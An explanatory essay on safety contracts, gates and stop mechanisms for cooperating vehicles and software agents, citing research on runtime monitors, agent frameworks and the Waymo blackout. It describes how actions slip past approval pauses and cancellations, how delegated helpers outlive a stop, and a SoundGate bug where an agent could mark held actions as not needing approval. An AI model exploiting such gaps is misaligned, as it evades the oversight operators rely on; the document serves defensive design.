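Engineers can check the contracts of two known haulers in advance, but not those of every hauler that might arrive next year. Conditional safety certificates, or ConSerts, let the machines do part of this work. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture*, an introduction by the German research institute, explains that each certificate lists guarantees the machine can give, demands it makes of other machines, and run-time evidence, which the machine collects itself or a person confirms. Logical "and" and "or" operations connect these parts. For the lead hauler, a certificate might contain

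stops in 8 to 12 metres = (load at most 20 tonnes) and (brake test passed today).

Safety engineers write the certificates while developing each machine, and software uses them at two later stages. At composition time, when machines form a group, the software checks whether the guarantees offered could meet the demands. At evaluation time, a monitor on each machine repeatedly checks which guarantees currently hold and sends the result to the other machines. A hauler whose brake test is out of date would pass the first check but fail the second.

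A demand can set both a minimum and a maximum stopping distance. If the follower demands a range of 8 to 12 metres, the software can require the leader's guaranteed range to lie inside it, so 9 to 11 metres matches and 3 to 11 does not. For other quantities, the guaranteed range must contain the demanded one.

In Fraunhofer IESE's worked example, a robot arm shares a workspace with a person. A laser scanner guarantees that nobody can reach the arm for a certain time, assuming that people approach at up to 1.6 metres per second. If the scanner's zone extends 1.6 metres beyond the distance needed to cover its own delays and errors, it can guarantee 1 second. Network delay reduces that time. Suppose the arm needs 0.7 seconds to stop at full speed and 0.3 seconds at low speed. With 0.9 seconds left, it can run at full speed, and with 0.5 seconds left, it has to slow down but doesn't have to stop.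 Certificates with several levels can therefore allow some work that a simple gate would block.

The monitor treats unknown evidence as false, so a broken sensor removes a guarantee. It also takes a majority vote over recent samples so that a single bad reading doesn't change the result, but this adds delay. With three samples in the vote and ten samples a second, a real change could take up to 0.2 seconds to have an effect, and a hauler moving at 5 metres per second travels a metre in that time. The gate's time to act has to include this delay.

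ConSerts do not easily handle machines that depend on each other in a circle. The software adds a machine to the group only if machines already there can meet its requirements. On a quarry road that forms a loop, each hauler follows another, so no hauler could join first. Engineers might avoid this by giving each hauler one certificate for stopping and another for following. Manufacturers must also agree on the names, units and meanings of the guarantees, a task Fraunhofer IESE expects standards organisations to take on. The software checks only the conditions that engineers have written down, so it cannot detect a danger they overlooked.

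### Degraded modes in a platoon

In a platoon, several trucks drive close together, and the followers respond to radio messages from the leader. A contract for normal driving assumes that these messages arrive. If the radio fails, the trucks need another contract, for a degraded mode in which they can continue safely with less capability.

Suppose the trucks travel at 22 metres per second (about 80 km/h), 10 metres apart, and can all brake at 5 metres per second squared. A follower starts to brake 0.1 seconds after the leader with the radio, but 1 second after it with only its own radar. Because the trucks brake equally hard, the gap they need is the speed multiplied by this delay, which is 2.2 metres with the radio and 22 metres without it.

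When the radio fails, the followers are therefore 12 metres too close. If a follower slows by 2 metres per second, it takes 6 seconds to open the gap, and neither the contract for normal driving nor the one for radar-only driving covers those 6 seconds. The changeover needs its own contract, which might limit the leader's braking to 4 metres per second squared. After 5 seconds of braking at that limit, the leader is 50 metres behind where it would have been at constant speed. A follower that started braking 1 second later, but at 5 metres per second squared, is 40 metres behind where it would have been. The gap has then shrunk by 10 metres, which is the most it will shrink.

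| Mode | What a follower may assume | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| Radio working | Messages arrive within 0.1 seconds | 2.2 metres |
| Changeover | The leader brakes at no more than 4 m/s² | 10 metres |
| Radar only | The leader brakes at no more than 5 m/s² | 22 metres |

Gentler braking increases the leader's stopping distance from about 48 metres to 60, so the leader must detect obstacles from further away or drive more slowly. It must also detect the radio failure. If it brakes fully before detecting that the followers' acknowledgements have stopped, the 10-metre gap is too short.

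A new member can change the limits on existing members. If a truck with a radar response time of 1.5 seconds joins the platoon, the leader's braking limit during a changeover falls from 4 to 3.2 metres per second squared. The platoon must either accept the lower limit or keep a longer gap in front of the new truck.

### Fallback controllers that have to switch together

In the platoon, a follower can change mode safely only if the leader changes too. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) deals with this problem inside one machine. It extends Simplex, in which a trusted fallback takes over from an unverified controller, to machines with several controllers.

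A single Simplex design around the whole machine would be hard to verify, because ten components that can each use a main controller or a fallback have 1,024 possible combinations. Giving each component an independent Simplex design isn't enough, because the components affect one another. Phan and colleagues therefore give each component a contract and its own switching rule, and use the contracts to prove that the whole system is safe. Their proof uses the rule that if one component ensures *q* whenever *p* holds, and another always ensures *p*, then together they ensure *q*.

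Their example is a small rover that must visit several targets without running out of power. It has no map, so when the battery is low, its planning component sends it back to the last charging station it passed. This is safe only if the navigation component can get the rover there on the remaining energy. The normal navigation controller does not guarantee this. Its fallback controller retraces the outward path, so it can guarantee that the return uses little more energy than the outward trip. Navigation must therefore switch to its fallback whenever planning does, and a direct signal between the two components triggers the switch.

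The contract also determines when to turn back. Let *F* be the energy used since the last station and ε the allowance for errors on the way back. The rover turns back when its battery level *B* satisfies

*B* ≤ *E*<sub>step</sub> + *E*<sub>return</sub> + *E*<sub>turn</sub> + (1 + ε)*F*.

The first three terms cover one more planning period at full power, the return from there, and a turn on the spot. In the simulation, they totaled about 5.6 units of a 100-unit battery. The engineers could work out this rule from the navigation contract without examining how navigation works.

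In the simulated trip Phan and colleagues describe, the rover turned back with 29.07 units and reached the station with 0.07. It then recharged and went on to its last target. The rule was therefore hardly wasteful, but the simulation assumed perfect motors and position estimates and set ε to zero. If the return had used 1% more energy than planned, the rover would have stopped before reaching the station.

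One team designed all the rover's components, so it could wire a signal between them. Two companies with vehicles in the same quarry would have to agree on the signal, how quickly it must arrive and what to do if it doesn't. These terms are the notice and time-to-act clauses of their gates' contracts.

### When each gate has only part of the information

Some rules depend on facts that no single gate can observe. Decentralised supervisory control is the theory of what several gates can enforce together when each observes only some events and can block only some actions.

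A gate is maximally permissive if it blocks nothing that it could safely allow. If one gate can observe everything, there is a single most permissive safe policy, because the gate can allow whatever any safe policy allows. With several gates, there may be no single most permissive safe policy.

Suppose a two-lane bridge in the quarry can carry a limited weight. A gate at each end weighs the hauler there but has no information about the other one. The site combines the two gates' decisions to determine whether both haulers may cross together. It can use either of two defaults:

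- Under "permit unless some gate forbids", the haulers may cross unless at least one gate objects. This enforces the rule exactly if, in every unsafe case, at least one gate can tell that crossing is unsafe.
- Under "forbid unless some gate permits", the haulers must wait unless at least one gate approves. This enforces the rule exactly if, in every safe case, at least one gate can tell that crossing is safe.

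Which default works depends on the weights and the limit.

| Possible weights (tonnes) | Bridge limit (tonnes) | Default that enforces the rule exactly | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 or 40 | 50 | Permit unless some gate forbids | A gate that measures 40 can always object |
| 20 or 40 | 60 | Forbid unless some gate permits | A gate that measures 20 can always approve |
| 20, 30 or 40 | 60 | Neither | A gate that measures 30 cannot tell whether the total is safe |

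In the last case, six of the nine combinations of weights are safe. If either gate may approve when it measures 20 tonnes, the haulers can cross in five of the six, but two 30-tonne haulers have to wait. If instead each gate objects only when it measures 40 tonnes, two 30-tonne haulers can cross, but a 20-tonne and a 40-tonne hauler cannot. Both policies are safe, and each allows a combination that the other blocks. To allow all six, one gate has to send its measurement to the other.

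The default also determines what happens when a gate loses its connection. Under "permit unless some gate forbids", a disconnected gate can't stop anything. Claude Code's hooks work this way when their server is disconnected. If the default is "forbid unless some gate permits", safe haulers may wait unnecessarily because the disconnected gate can't approve them.

Even if every gate enforces its rule correctly, the group can reach a deadlock, in which each system waits for another. Suppose one hauler at the loader has to leave by a single-lane ramp, while another on the ramp has to reach the loader. One gate blocks entry to the occupied ramp, the other blocks entry to the occupied loader, and neither hauler can move. A gate that kept the second hauler off the ramp until the first had left would have prevented the deadlock, so an extra block at the right moment can let more work get done.

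Designers therefore have to require freedom from deadlock separately from safety. For software that communicates by messages, Barbanera (2026) proves in *Safe Composition of CFSM Systems via Partial Gateways* that two deadlock-free systems can remain deadlock-free when connected by gateways, which are components that forward chosen messages, not safety gates. The proof requires that the forwarding plan itself be deadlock-free and that no component used as a connection point have a state in which it could either send or receive. The result covers only deadlocks in which components wait for messages, so two haulers could still block each other on a ramp.

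### Several gates on one software agent

A bill-paying agent might have separate gates for spending, privacy and fraud. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, August 2026) states conditions under which such gates work together. Some gates in the framework are monitors that enforce safety rules. Others accept a task as finished only if there is evidence, such as a passed software test or, for the bill-paying agent, a confirmation from the bank.

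If each monitor enforces its own rule, the combined system enforces all the rules and accepts the work only with evidence for every task. This holds under two conditions:

- No two monitors may observe the same kinds of events.
- The programs that verify the evidence for different tasks must be independent of one another.

Ng and colleagues rely on a standard proof about combining finite-state monitors and do not test the result on working agents.

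The condition on events is strict. The result doesn't apply to a spending gate and a fraud gate, for example, because both need to observe payments. When gates observe the same events, each can follow its own rule and the company can still lose the protection it wanted from one of them. Suppose gate A allows a payment above $10,000 only after the agent has emailed the finance director, and gate B blocks emails that contain account numbers. If the agent writes the director an email containing an account number, gate A records the email, gate B then blocks it, and gate A allows the payment although the director has received nothing.

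The company could fix this by having gate A record only emails that have been sent. Two gates that only block, and that record only actions that took effect, can safely observe the same events, because an action goes through only if neither gate blocks it. The gates could still leave the agent with nothing useful to do. For example, if the bank's rules required an account number in the email, the agent could never make a large payment.

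When monitors share events, Ng and colleagues recommend assume-guarantee contracts, but checking these can take much more work than checking each monitor separately. Six monitors with ten states each have 60 states to check separately, but may have a million (10<sup>6</sup>) combinations if they interact. Ng and colleagues expect the monitors in real agent software to be small enough for the checks to be practical.

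Evidence also matters to other agents. If the payment agent wrongly reports that an invoice is paid, the supplier's agent may ship goods that nobody has paid for. Ng and colleagues examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven recorded tool outputs, but only two documented a gate that required evidence before accepting the work. One of those two was a benchmark rather than a product.

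### Requirements that leave out the neighbors

The lead hauler that stopped in 3 metres met the obvious requirement, to stop for the person, but broke an assumption the follower relied on. In *Contract-Based Agentic Systems Engineering* (October 2026), Damera, Matheu and Baras measured how often a similar omission lets unsafe designs through.

They used a simulated warehouse robot that had to follow a 12-metre route and stop at a dock, while keeping at least 0.40 metres away from a worker who crossed its path. The robot's perception, position tracking and drive were fixed. The missing part was the local controller, which sets the robot's speed and turning rate. The fixed parts depended on assumptions; for example, perception located people accurately only if the robot turned no faster than 0.8 radians per second while a person was in view.

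Damera and colleagues calculated a requirement for the missing part from the contract for the whole robot, *C*<sub>sys</sub> = (*A*<sub>s</sub>, *G*<sub>s</sub>), and the combined contract of the fixed parts, *C*<sub>fix</sub> = (*A*<sub>f</sub>, *G*<sub>f</sub>). The result is the quotient

*C*<sub>sys</sub>/*C*<sub>fix</sub> = (*A*<sub>s</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>f</sub>, (*G*<sub>s</sub> ∩ *A*<sub>f</sub>) ∪ ¬(*A*<sub>s</sub> ∩ *G*<sub>f</sub>)).

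The quotient is the most permissive requirement on the missing part that still guarantees the safety of the whole system. The missing part may rely on the system's assumptions and on the guarantees of its neighbors, but it must achieve the system's goal and keep its neighbors' assumptions true. In the quarry, the goal of stopping for the person sets the upper limit of 12 metres, and the follower's assumption sets the lower limit of 8.

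The controller cannot measure its true distance from the worker, so Damera and colleagues turned the quotient into a stricter requirement on the distance that perception reports. If the robot drives at its top speed of 0.5 metres per second with a report that will be 0.45 seconds old by the next command, the reported distance must be at least

0.74 + 0.5 × 0.45 + 1.5 × 0.45 ≈ 1.64 metres.

The 0.74 metres consist of the 0.40-metre clearance, 0.30 metres for perception error and 0.04 metres for small errors in the movement of the robot and worker. The other terms cover how far the robot and worker could have moved since the report. The reported distance needed to be only 0.40 metres under a requirement that covered the robot's mission alone and treated its neighbors as perfect.

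The researchers then tested 384 "governors", which change a route-following program's commands before they reach the drive. In effect, these are gates that can replace actions.

| Requirement | Designs admitted | Admitted designs that broke the system requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Mission only | 112 | 88 |
| Calculated from the neighbors' contracts | 12 | 0 |

The 88 unsafe designs failed when simulated with neighboring parts that were as inaccurate as their contracts allowed. The mission-only tests had used perfectly accurate neighboring parts, so they could not distinguish these designs from the 24 safe ones.

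A language model asked to choose from the menu did better than one might expect from these figures. Its first choice under the mission-only requirement was safe, and so were 17 of 20 further choices. It also chose a safe design when given only a written description, though the description included the neighbors' limits. Under every requirement, it turned to the menu only after failing to write an acceptable controller of its own.

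Ordinary testing did not expose the danger. The researchers ran four of the model's choices, including one of the unsafe designs, 30 times each with the complete simulated robot. Every run met the system requirement, though 30 successful runs cannot rule out a failure rate of almost one in ten. They then searched for difficult conditions that the neighbors' contracts still allowed. Under those conditions, the unsafe design came too close to the worker in 6 of 22 runs, once within 0.14 metres. The design chosen under the calculated requirement stayed more than 1.4 metres away in all four of its runs. The 6 in 22 result is not an estimate of how often the unsafe design would fail in ordinary use, because the researchers had looked for conditions in which it would fail.

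The calculated requirement also rejected safe designs. In an earlier round with 288 simpler governors, 24 were safe but only 12 met the requirement. When perception reports could be up to 0.80 seconds old, 12 designs were still safe but none met the calculated requirement, while the same 120 as before met the mission-only requirement. An engineer who followed the calculated requirement would have had to find a better design or a faster perception system.

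Damera and colleagues had the contracts of all the fixed parts and corrected several of them after test runs. An independent hauler company might not know how its own machine behaves at its limits, or might refuse to disclose this. Without that information, nobody can calculate a sound requirement for the machine's neighbors.

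## How far a stop reaches and how it is released

Even if a gate's contract correctly states what should happen after a stop, the stop may not reach every action it should block. When a company pauses or cancels its bill-paying agent, it expects payments to stop until someone lets the agent continue. In *Stop Means Stop*, Khan (2026) tested whether six widely used software frameworks for building agents meet that expectation.

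### What a stop should guarantee

Agent frameworks typically offer a pause for approval, a way to cancel a run, and time limits. From the names and manuals of these controls, Khan works out four conditions that users would expect to hold:

- Approval: while the agent waits for a decision, no action that the gate covers takes effect.
- Rejection: a rejected action never takes effect.
- Resumption: each action takes effect at most once, even if the agent stops and resumes.
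- Cancellation: once the user learns that a run has stopped or timed out, nothing more from that run takes effect.

An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, for example when a payment request reaches the bank. The frameworks don't formally guarantee these conditions, so Khan leaves open whether a failure is a bug or a design choice.

### Acting beside a paused branch

Frameworks save time by running several actions in parallel within one step. Suppose the bill-paying agent proposes, in the same step, to change a supplier's bank details and to pay that supplier's invoice. The change needs approval, so its branch pauses, but the payment is on a parallel branch and goes through while the bookkeeper is still reading the request. Rejecting the change is then too late to stop the payment. Khan calls this a sibling leak.

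Khan tested the frameworks with small fixed programs, without a language model, so the results depend only on how each framework handles a stop.

| Framework | Parallel action during an approval pause | Action repeated on resuming | Action after cancellation | Action after a reported timeout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes | No |
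| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes | No, but it reports the timeout only after the action |

Actions got past the approval pause in all five of the other frameworks. CrewAI has no such pause, because it asks for a person's feedback only after a tool has run.

In a further test, Khan generated 1,000 random workflows for LangGraph. All 577 actions that ran in parallel with the pause in the same step took effect before the decision. None of the 694 actions took effect early if they came in a later step or had to wait behind the gate. The parallel actions took effect before the framework returned control to anyone who could decide, so a quicker reviewer would not have helped.

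The repeated actions have a different cause. When LangGraph resumes, it runs the interrupted step again from the beginning, so an agent that paid an invoice just before the pause would pay it twice. The three frameworks that passed this test keep a record of completed work.

Whether cancellation works depends on details that a user is unlikely to notice. In Python, three of the frameworks could cleanly cancel a tool written to allow interruption, but could not do so for a tool running on a separate thread. LangGraph.js could not cancel even the first kind.

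Companies could instead use Temporal, an engine that resumes long-running programs after crashes. In Khan's tests, it did not repeat completed actions, but it let a parallel action through during a pause for approval. Its manual doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch would pause the others.

### How often agents trigger a leak

A sibling leak can happen only if an agent proposes the right combination of actions at once. Khan ran four language models on three tasks in LangGraph, with 100 live runs per model on each task. An action took effect during the approval pause in 215 of the 1,200 runs.

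| Model | Runs with a leak, out of 300 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 133 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 |
| DeepSeek | 0 |

Khan chose the three tasks because they tend to trigger leaks, so these figures do not show how often leaks occur in ordinary use. The test program also put the important action on a branch beside the approval pause. As Khan acknowledges, this made a leak nearly certain whenever a model proposed that action together with another call. The models determined only how often the two were proposed together.

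On ordinary tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service for shops and airlines, GPT-4o and Claude produced 71 batches of calls that contained an important action. None of these batches also contained a harmless look-up, the combination that caused the 215 leaks. But 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more important actions. In a separate test with tasks that called for two important actions, such as releasing software and announcing it, GPT-4o proposed both at once in all 500 runs.

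Khan also collected 13 public reports of related failures. Some users saw work repeat after a pause or continue after a cancellation, but nobody reported an action taking effect while they were deciding on another. A company could easily miss such a leak because the log would just show a completed action. It also can't rely on the agent to keep acting in sequence, because a new model or a different kind of task may change that behavior.

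### SoundGate

Khan's remedy is SoundGate, a gate that runs as a separate program outside the framework. Each action has a label for its run and a key that identifies the action, such as "pay invoice 1047". Before a tool acts, it must ask SoundGate, which applies these rules in order:

1. If someone has cancelled the run, refuse.
2. If SoundGate has already released this action, refuse it as a duplicate.
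3. If someone has rejected it, refuse.
4. If it needs approval, hold it until a person decides.
5. Otherwise, release it.

The payment now waits at the gate, but the framework's other branches can still read data and calculate in parallel. In the live tests, SoundGate stopped the leak in all 1,200 runs.

The second rule works only if an action keeps its key when the framework repeats it. If the software creates a new key for each attempt, SoundGate treats the second payment of invoice 1047 as a new action.

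SoundGate also depends on complete mediation, since a tool that never requests permission can act freely. Adding the request to a tool takes about 22 lines of reusable Python, but developers have to find every tool that needs it. Khan therefore used Linux controls to block all network connections except the one to SoundGate, so that a tool the developers missed fails with an error instead of acting unnoticed. Files and shared memory need further restrictions, and Khan did not build equivalents for other operating systems.

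Khan used several formal methods to verify a model of SoundGate's decision rules, including a search of about 75 million states and a proof that covers any number of runs and actions. Khan also compared the model with the working program on 12 million random operations and found no difference, which is strong test evidence that the two match but not proof. The network code, the standard software library and the mechanism for running copies of SoundGate on several computers remain unverified.

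The checks found errors. In an early version, an agent could mark a held action as needing no approval and resubmit it, and SoundGate would release it. The original request stayed on hold, so a later approval could release the action a second time.

SoundGate adds little delay. A request typically took 53 microseconds on one computer, or roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds when SoundGate saved decisions to disk in batches before replying. In 20 τ-bench episodes with automatic approval, it released all 20 of the agent's legitimate changes and added about 1 millisecond to each. Twenty episodes are too few to rule out a loss in completed tasks, and the measured delay doesn't include the time a person would take to approve a change.

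A gate of this kind cannot recall an action it has already released. If a payment has separate steps for reserving the money and collecting it, rejecting the collection leaves the money reserved. If SoundGate stops working, tools must refuse to act, which halts the agent's outside work.

### Stopping work that an agent has delegated

If the bill-paying agent divides 200 invoices among four helper agents, one of them run by another company, the helpers may keep paying after someone cancels the main agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this danger and recommends that interrupting an agent also interrupt any agents it started.

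Passing on the stop message may not be enough, because most cancellations are only requests. *Airlock* (2026), which is unrelated to the program that checks proofs for contracts, compares the stop controls of several frameworks. In A2A, a protocol for assigning tasks between agents, an operator has to cancel tasks one by one, and the protocol does not guarantee that a cancellation will succeed. In Microsoft's Semantic Kernel, agents that have already received their messages continue. Killing a process is the only forced stop in the comparison.

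These controls also don't find the agents that have used a bad result. If a helper misreads an exchange rate and passes it to an agent that sets prices, stopping the helper leaves the wrong prices in place. The pricing agent isn't working for the helper, so a stop that follows only the chain of delegation would miss it.

A company can also withdraw the agents' permissions. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that cancelling an access token does not stop work that a provider has already accepted under it. A complete stop also has to cover permissions derived from the original one and messages still in transit. If work serves two runs and only one is stopped, the work should continue under the other run's authority.

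Permissions that expire quickly limit how long a helper that the stop missed can keep acting. If a helper makes 6 payments a minute and has to renew its permission every 10 minutes, it can make at most 60 payments after the company stops granting renewals. With a 1-minute permission the limit is 6, but a brief loss of connection could then interrupt legitimate work.

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind propose that large groups of agents operate in a controlled market that tracks every process an agent starts or delegates. Authorised people could stop a single action or a whole agent, and automated overseers might have the same power where people would be too slow. The market would also need a safe way to resume work if a stop proves unwarranted. The researchers have not tested this proposal.

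Even a complete list of helpers can go out of date during a stop. While an operator cancels the first three helpers, the fourth might hand its invoices to a fifth that isn't listed. The operator should therefore block new delegation and outside actions for the whole run before stopping individual helpers. SoundGate's first rule does part of this if every helper uses the same run label and sends its actions through the gate.

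### One machine, its group or the whole site

A stop can also reach too far. Suppose 20 haulers work in a quarry and each moves 60 tonnes an hour. A 10-minute stop reduces output by 10 tonnes if it affects one hauler, 50 if it affects the five on one road, and 200 if it affects the whole site. How far the stop should spread depends on which machines share the danger or rely on the stopped one.

| What stops | When it makes sense | What can go wrong |
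|---|---|---|
| One hauler | It has a fault that affects no other machine | The hauler behind may hit it |
| All haulers on one road | A person is on that road | The stopped haulers may block the way for rescuers |
| The whole site | The positioning system that all haulers use is giving wrong positions | Every machine needs checking before work resumes |

Stopping everything can create new hazards, even when it seems the cautious choice because nobody knows how far a fault extends. The robotaxis that stopped together in Wuhan became obstacles for one another and for everyone else.

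A machine may also have several ways to stop. Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021), in *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, argue that vehicles need a hierarchy of minimal risk conditions because their faults differ. The hierarchy keeps a small fault from causing the most disruptive stop. A car that has lost one of several cameras might drive slowly to the next exit, one with a more serious fault might stop on the hard shoulder, and one that can barely steer might have to stop in its lane.

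*A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles* (2023), a Swedish classification that also covers vehicles working together, lists three factors that determine whether a stopping position is acceptable: the risk of the position, how often vehicles use it and how long they stay there. If a fleet makes *n* stops a year, each lasting *t* hours, in a place with an average of *r* collisions per hour of standing, it can expect

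*n* × *r* × *t*

collisions a year. With 200 stops of 6 minutes each and one collision per 100 hours, this comes to 0.2. If help takes an hour to arrive, it rises to 2, although the cars stop just as often and in the same places. A company can therefore make its stops safer by releasing cars sooner.

The best stopping position for one vehicle may be bad for a group. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) note that a hard shoulder may not have room for several vehicles. They also describe a 2023 paper by Vu and colleagues that introduces "concerted" manoeuvres, in which several vehicles coordinate how they reach a minimal risk condition. In the quarry, a hauler with a minor fault on a single-lane ramp might first drive off the ramp so that the hauler behind can leave it too. If each hauler stopped as soon as possible, both would end up on the ramp.

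### Graded restrictions for groups of agents

Software agents can have a similar hierarchy. Tomašev and colleagues propose "circuit breakers", which automatically slow or halt agents when a sign of danger, such as a sudden rise in transactions between them, passes a threshold. The mildest measures would raise the price of transactions or limit how many requests particular agents can make. The strongest would pause all non-essential activity in the market. After a halt, someone would have to identify the problem and, if necessary, contain it before full operation resumed.

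A rate limit reduces harm while leaving most work possible, but it doesn't prevent any particular bad action. A faulty payment agent limited to 6 payments an hour instead of 60 can still make a ruinous payment on its first attempt. Rate limits therefore suit harms that build up over many small actions.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) uses the links between agents to decide how far a stop should spread. In its simulation of 17 agents, one agent failed and the software blocked the 6 that depended on it, 2 directly and 4 through other agents, while the other 10 kept working. One of the blocked agents also received input from elsewhere, so it might have been able to do some of its work safely. The simulation assumed a complete map of the links, but a real company might not know, for example, that its pricing agent reads a helper's exchange rates.

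### Spreading stops over time and place

When many vehicles have to stop for the same reason, someone can tell them to stop at different points. *Prototyping and Evaluation of Infrastructure-assisted Transition of Control for Cooperative Automated Vehicles* (Coll-Perales, Schulte-Tigges and colleagues, 2021) reports a test of this with a prototype car on an airport runway in Griesheim, Germany. The car approached simulated roadworks where it was not allowed to drive itself. It asked its driver to take over, waited 10 seconds without a response, and then had to stop. The location of the free parking spaces beside the lane varied between tests.

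In one version, a roadside transmitter sent every car the same warning, and the car asked its driver to take over when it was 500 metres from the roadworks. It travelled 166 metres while waiting for the driver and another 150 while slowing from 60 to 20 km/h. It had then passed any free space in those 316 metres and had only 184 metres left in which to park. In the other version, the transmitter advised each car individually on when to ask its driver and where to park.

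| Information the car received | How far it could search at low speed | Tests in which it parked in a free space |
|---|---|---|
| General warning | No search | 12.5% |
| General warning | 50 metres | 50% |
| General warning | Up to the roadworks | 62.5% |
| Individual advice | No search needed | 100% |

After each failed search, the car stopped in the driving lane. The longest of the three searches succeeded most often, but when it failed, the car stopped only about 2 metres from the roadworks, where it was most likely to block traffic.

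The transmitter could also vary the point at which each car asked its driver to take over, so that cars travelling together would not all ask at once. In the variant that spread these points most widely, the car sometimes drove up to 280 metres at 20 km/h before reaching its space. It avoided this slow stretch when it could use information about its own brakes to decide when to slow down.

The 50 tests show that individual advice can work on a real car. But the researchers gave the transmitter the locations of the free spaces, so it did not have to find them. They also spread the takeover points across separate runs, so the tests never had several cars stopping at the same time. The evidence that spreading these points helps traffic comes from earlier simulations, where spreading them cut the probability of coming within three seconds of a collision by 88%.

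### The San Francisco blackout, 20 December 2025

On a Saturday shortly before Christmas, nearly a third of San Francisco lost power. Traffic lights went dark on major roads, police directed traffic at some junctions, and the city's emergency managers advised people to stay at home.

The robotaxi company Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker before it crosses. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these checks out of caution when it had few cars on the road, and they had worked well in smaller power failures.

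Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that Saturday. But so many sent confirmation requests at about the same time that a backlog formed. Some waited for responses in already overcrowded streets, which made the congestion worse. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, describes cars that appeared to have stopped in junctions and traffic lanes, with some robotaxis blocking others.

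Waymo suspended service in the area. It told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves to avoid adding to the traffic.

The company later announced a software update that gives its cars information about regional power failures so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It also promised to revise its emergency plans and continue training first responders.

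Waymo's account omits how many cars stopped, how many requests they sent and how long they waited. The 7,000 crossings show that most of the system kept working, but not whether the confirmation checks prevented any accidents. Without knowing whether they did, nobody outside the company can tell whether fewer checks would be safe.

### When requests arrive faster than answers

A small check can stop a large fleet, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 10 remote workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 20 a minute. On a normal day, the cars send 12 requests a minute and rarely wait long. During a blackout they send 30 a minute, which is more than the workers can answer, so the queue keeps growing.

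If requests arrive at a rate λ and workers answer them at a lower rate μ, the backlog after *t* minutes is

(λ − μ)*t*.

Here the backlog grows by 10 requests a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and at 20 requests a minute the last one will wait 15 minutes. If the power then returns and requests fall to 12 a minute, the backlog shrinks by only 8 a minute and takes over 37 minutes to clear, so the delays last longer than the blackout.

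In a real fleet, the backlog would level off because waiting cars don't reach new junctions. Suppose each of 600 cars sends a request after an average of 20 minutes' driving. When 200 cars are waiting, the other 400 send only 20 requests a minute, which the workers can handle. But a third of the fleet is then standing still, and each request takes about 10 minutes to answer.

The company could hire more people, but it would need 15 on duty to handle 30 requests a minute, and most would have little to do on a normal day. It could also let the cars handle half of these situations alone, which would cut requests to 15 a minute and clear the backlog. Waymo's software update takes this approach, which removes some waiting but also some checks.

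Office agents can create the same backlog. If they hold 60 payments an hour for a bookkeeper who can review 40, the backlog grows by 20 payments every hour. SoundGate can work with a timer that rejects a held action if nobody decides in time. This is reasonable for a payment that the company can submit again. But rejecting a car's request to cross would leave it in the traffic lane, so the timer should instead trigger a move to a safer place if one is available.

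### Releasing cars as a system

Smith speculates that poor handling of the queue may have made the delays worse than the shortage of workers alone would have. He offers two other possible explanations, that the cars lost their wireless connection or that they rejected the remote workers' suggestions. Waymo's later account of a backlog supports the idea that there were too many requests, but does not show how the company ordered them.

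He also speculates that a jam of robotaxis blocking one another may be hard to clear if the company treats each car as independent rather than as part of a larger system. Suppose four robotaxis are lined up at a dark junction and the front car was the last to ask for help. If workers answer requests in the order they arrived, the three cars behind get permission to cross first but cannot move. By the time the front car leaves, traffic has changed and the others have to ask again.

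In the earlier example, if a quarter of the answers expire like this, the workers give only 15 useful answers a minute instead of 20, and the backlog grows by 15 a minute instead of 10. A better system would answer the front car first and give priority to cars that block an ambulance route or several other vehicles.

Order also matters in the quarry. The front hauler in a line should start first, but a warning to stop should reach the rear ones as early as possible. A control room that releases haulers in the order they stopped could send one into the back of the hauler ahead, unless the rear hauler's gate blocks the move.

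Smith argues more firmly that the definition of a minimal risk condition should set a minimum standard. A Level 4 car must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, and he says a car that simply pauses in a traffic lane, in a way a human driver would not, arguably doesn't qualify as Level 4. Under his standard, a car waiting for an answer would have to keep moving safely or find a suitable place to stop.

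### Restarting a software agent

An agent that resumes after a stop must not treat a cancelled task as completed. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a cancelled goal stay closed until the system explicitly approves a replacement. The system must check the new plan against the current situation, including everything the agent did before the stop. If the bill-paying agent had a budget of $10,000 and had spent $7,000, the new plan can spend at most $3,000. The plan must also keep the agent's remaining duties.

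An approval can also become outdated. While a payment waits, the supplier might cancel the invoice or the agent might find a mistake in it. SoundGate checks whether someone has cancelled the run or rejected the payment, but not whether the facts behind the request are still true. The company should check the invoice again before releasing a payment that has waited several days.

The gate also has to verify who is giving the approval. SoundGate can require each decision to carry a code that only someone with a secret key can produce. In a test, it refused forged approvals and accepted genuine ones. The code doesn't protect against a thief who has stolen the key or a bookkeeper who approves everything without reading it.

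### Who may restart a stopped vehicle

Kröger and Brettin compared the European rules for a car that has reached a minimal risk condition. These rules use a remote intervention operator, a trained person who can assess the car's situation from a distance and help it continue.

| Rule | Condition for leaving the stopped state |
|---|---|
| EU regulation | The car's self-checks, an operator or both must confirm that the cause of the stop has gone |
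| German regulation | The operator checks the manoeuvres that the car proposes, and must suggest another if the car asks for one |
| Swiss regulation | The operator checks the proposed manoeuvres, but only a driver at the car may move it if the automated system can't |
| ISO 23793-1 | A person must always interact with the system before it resumes |

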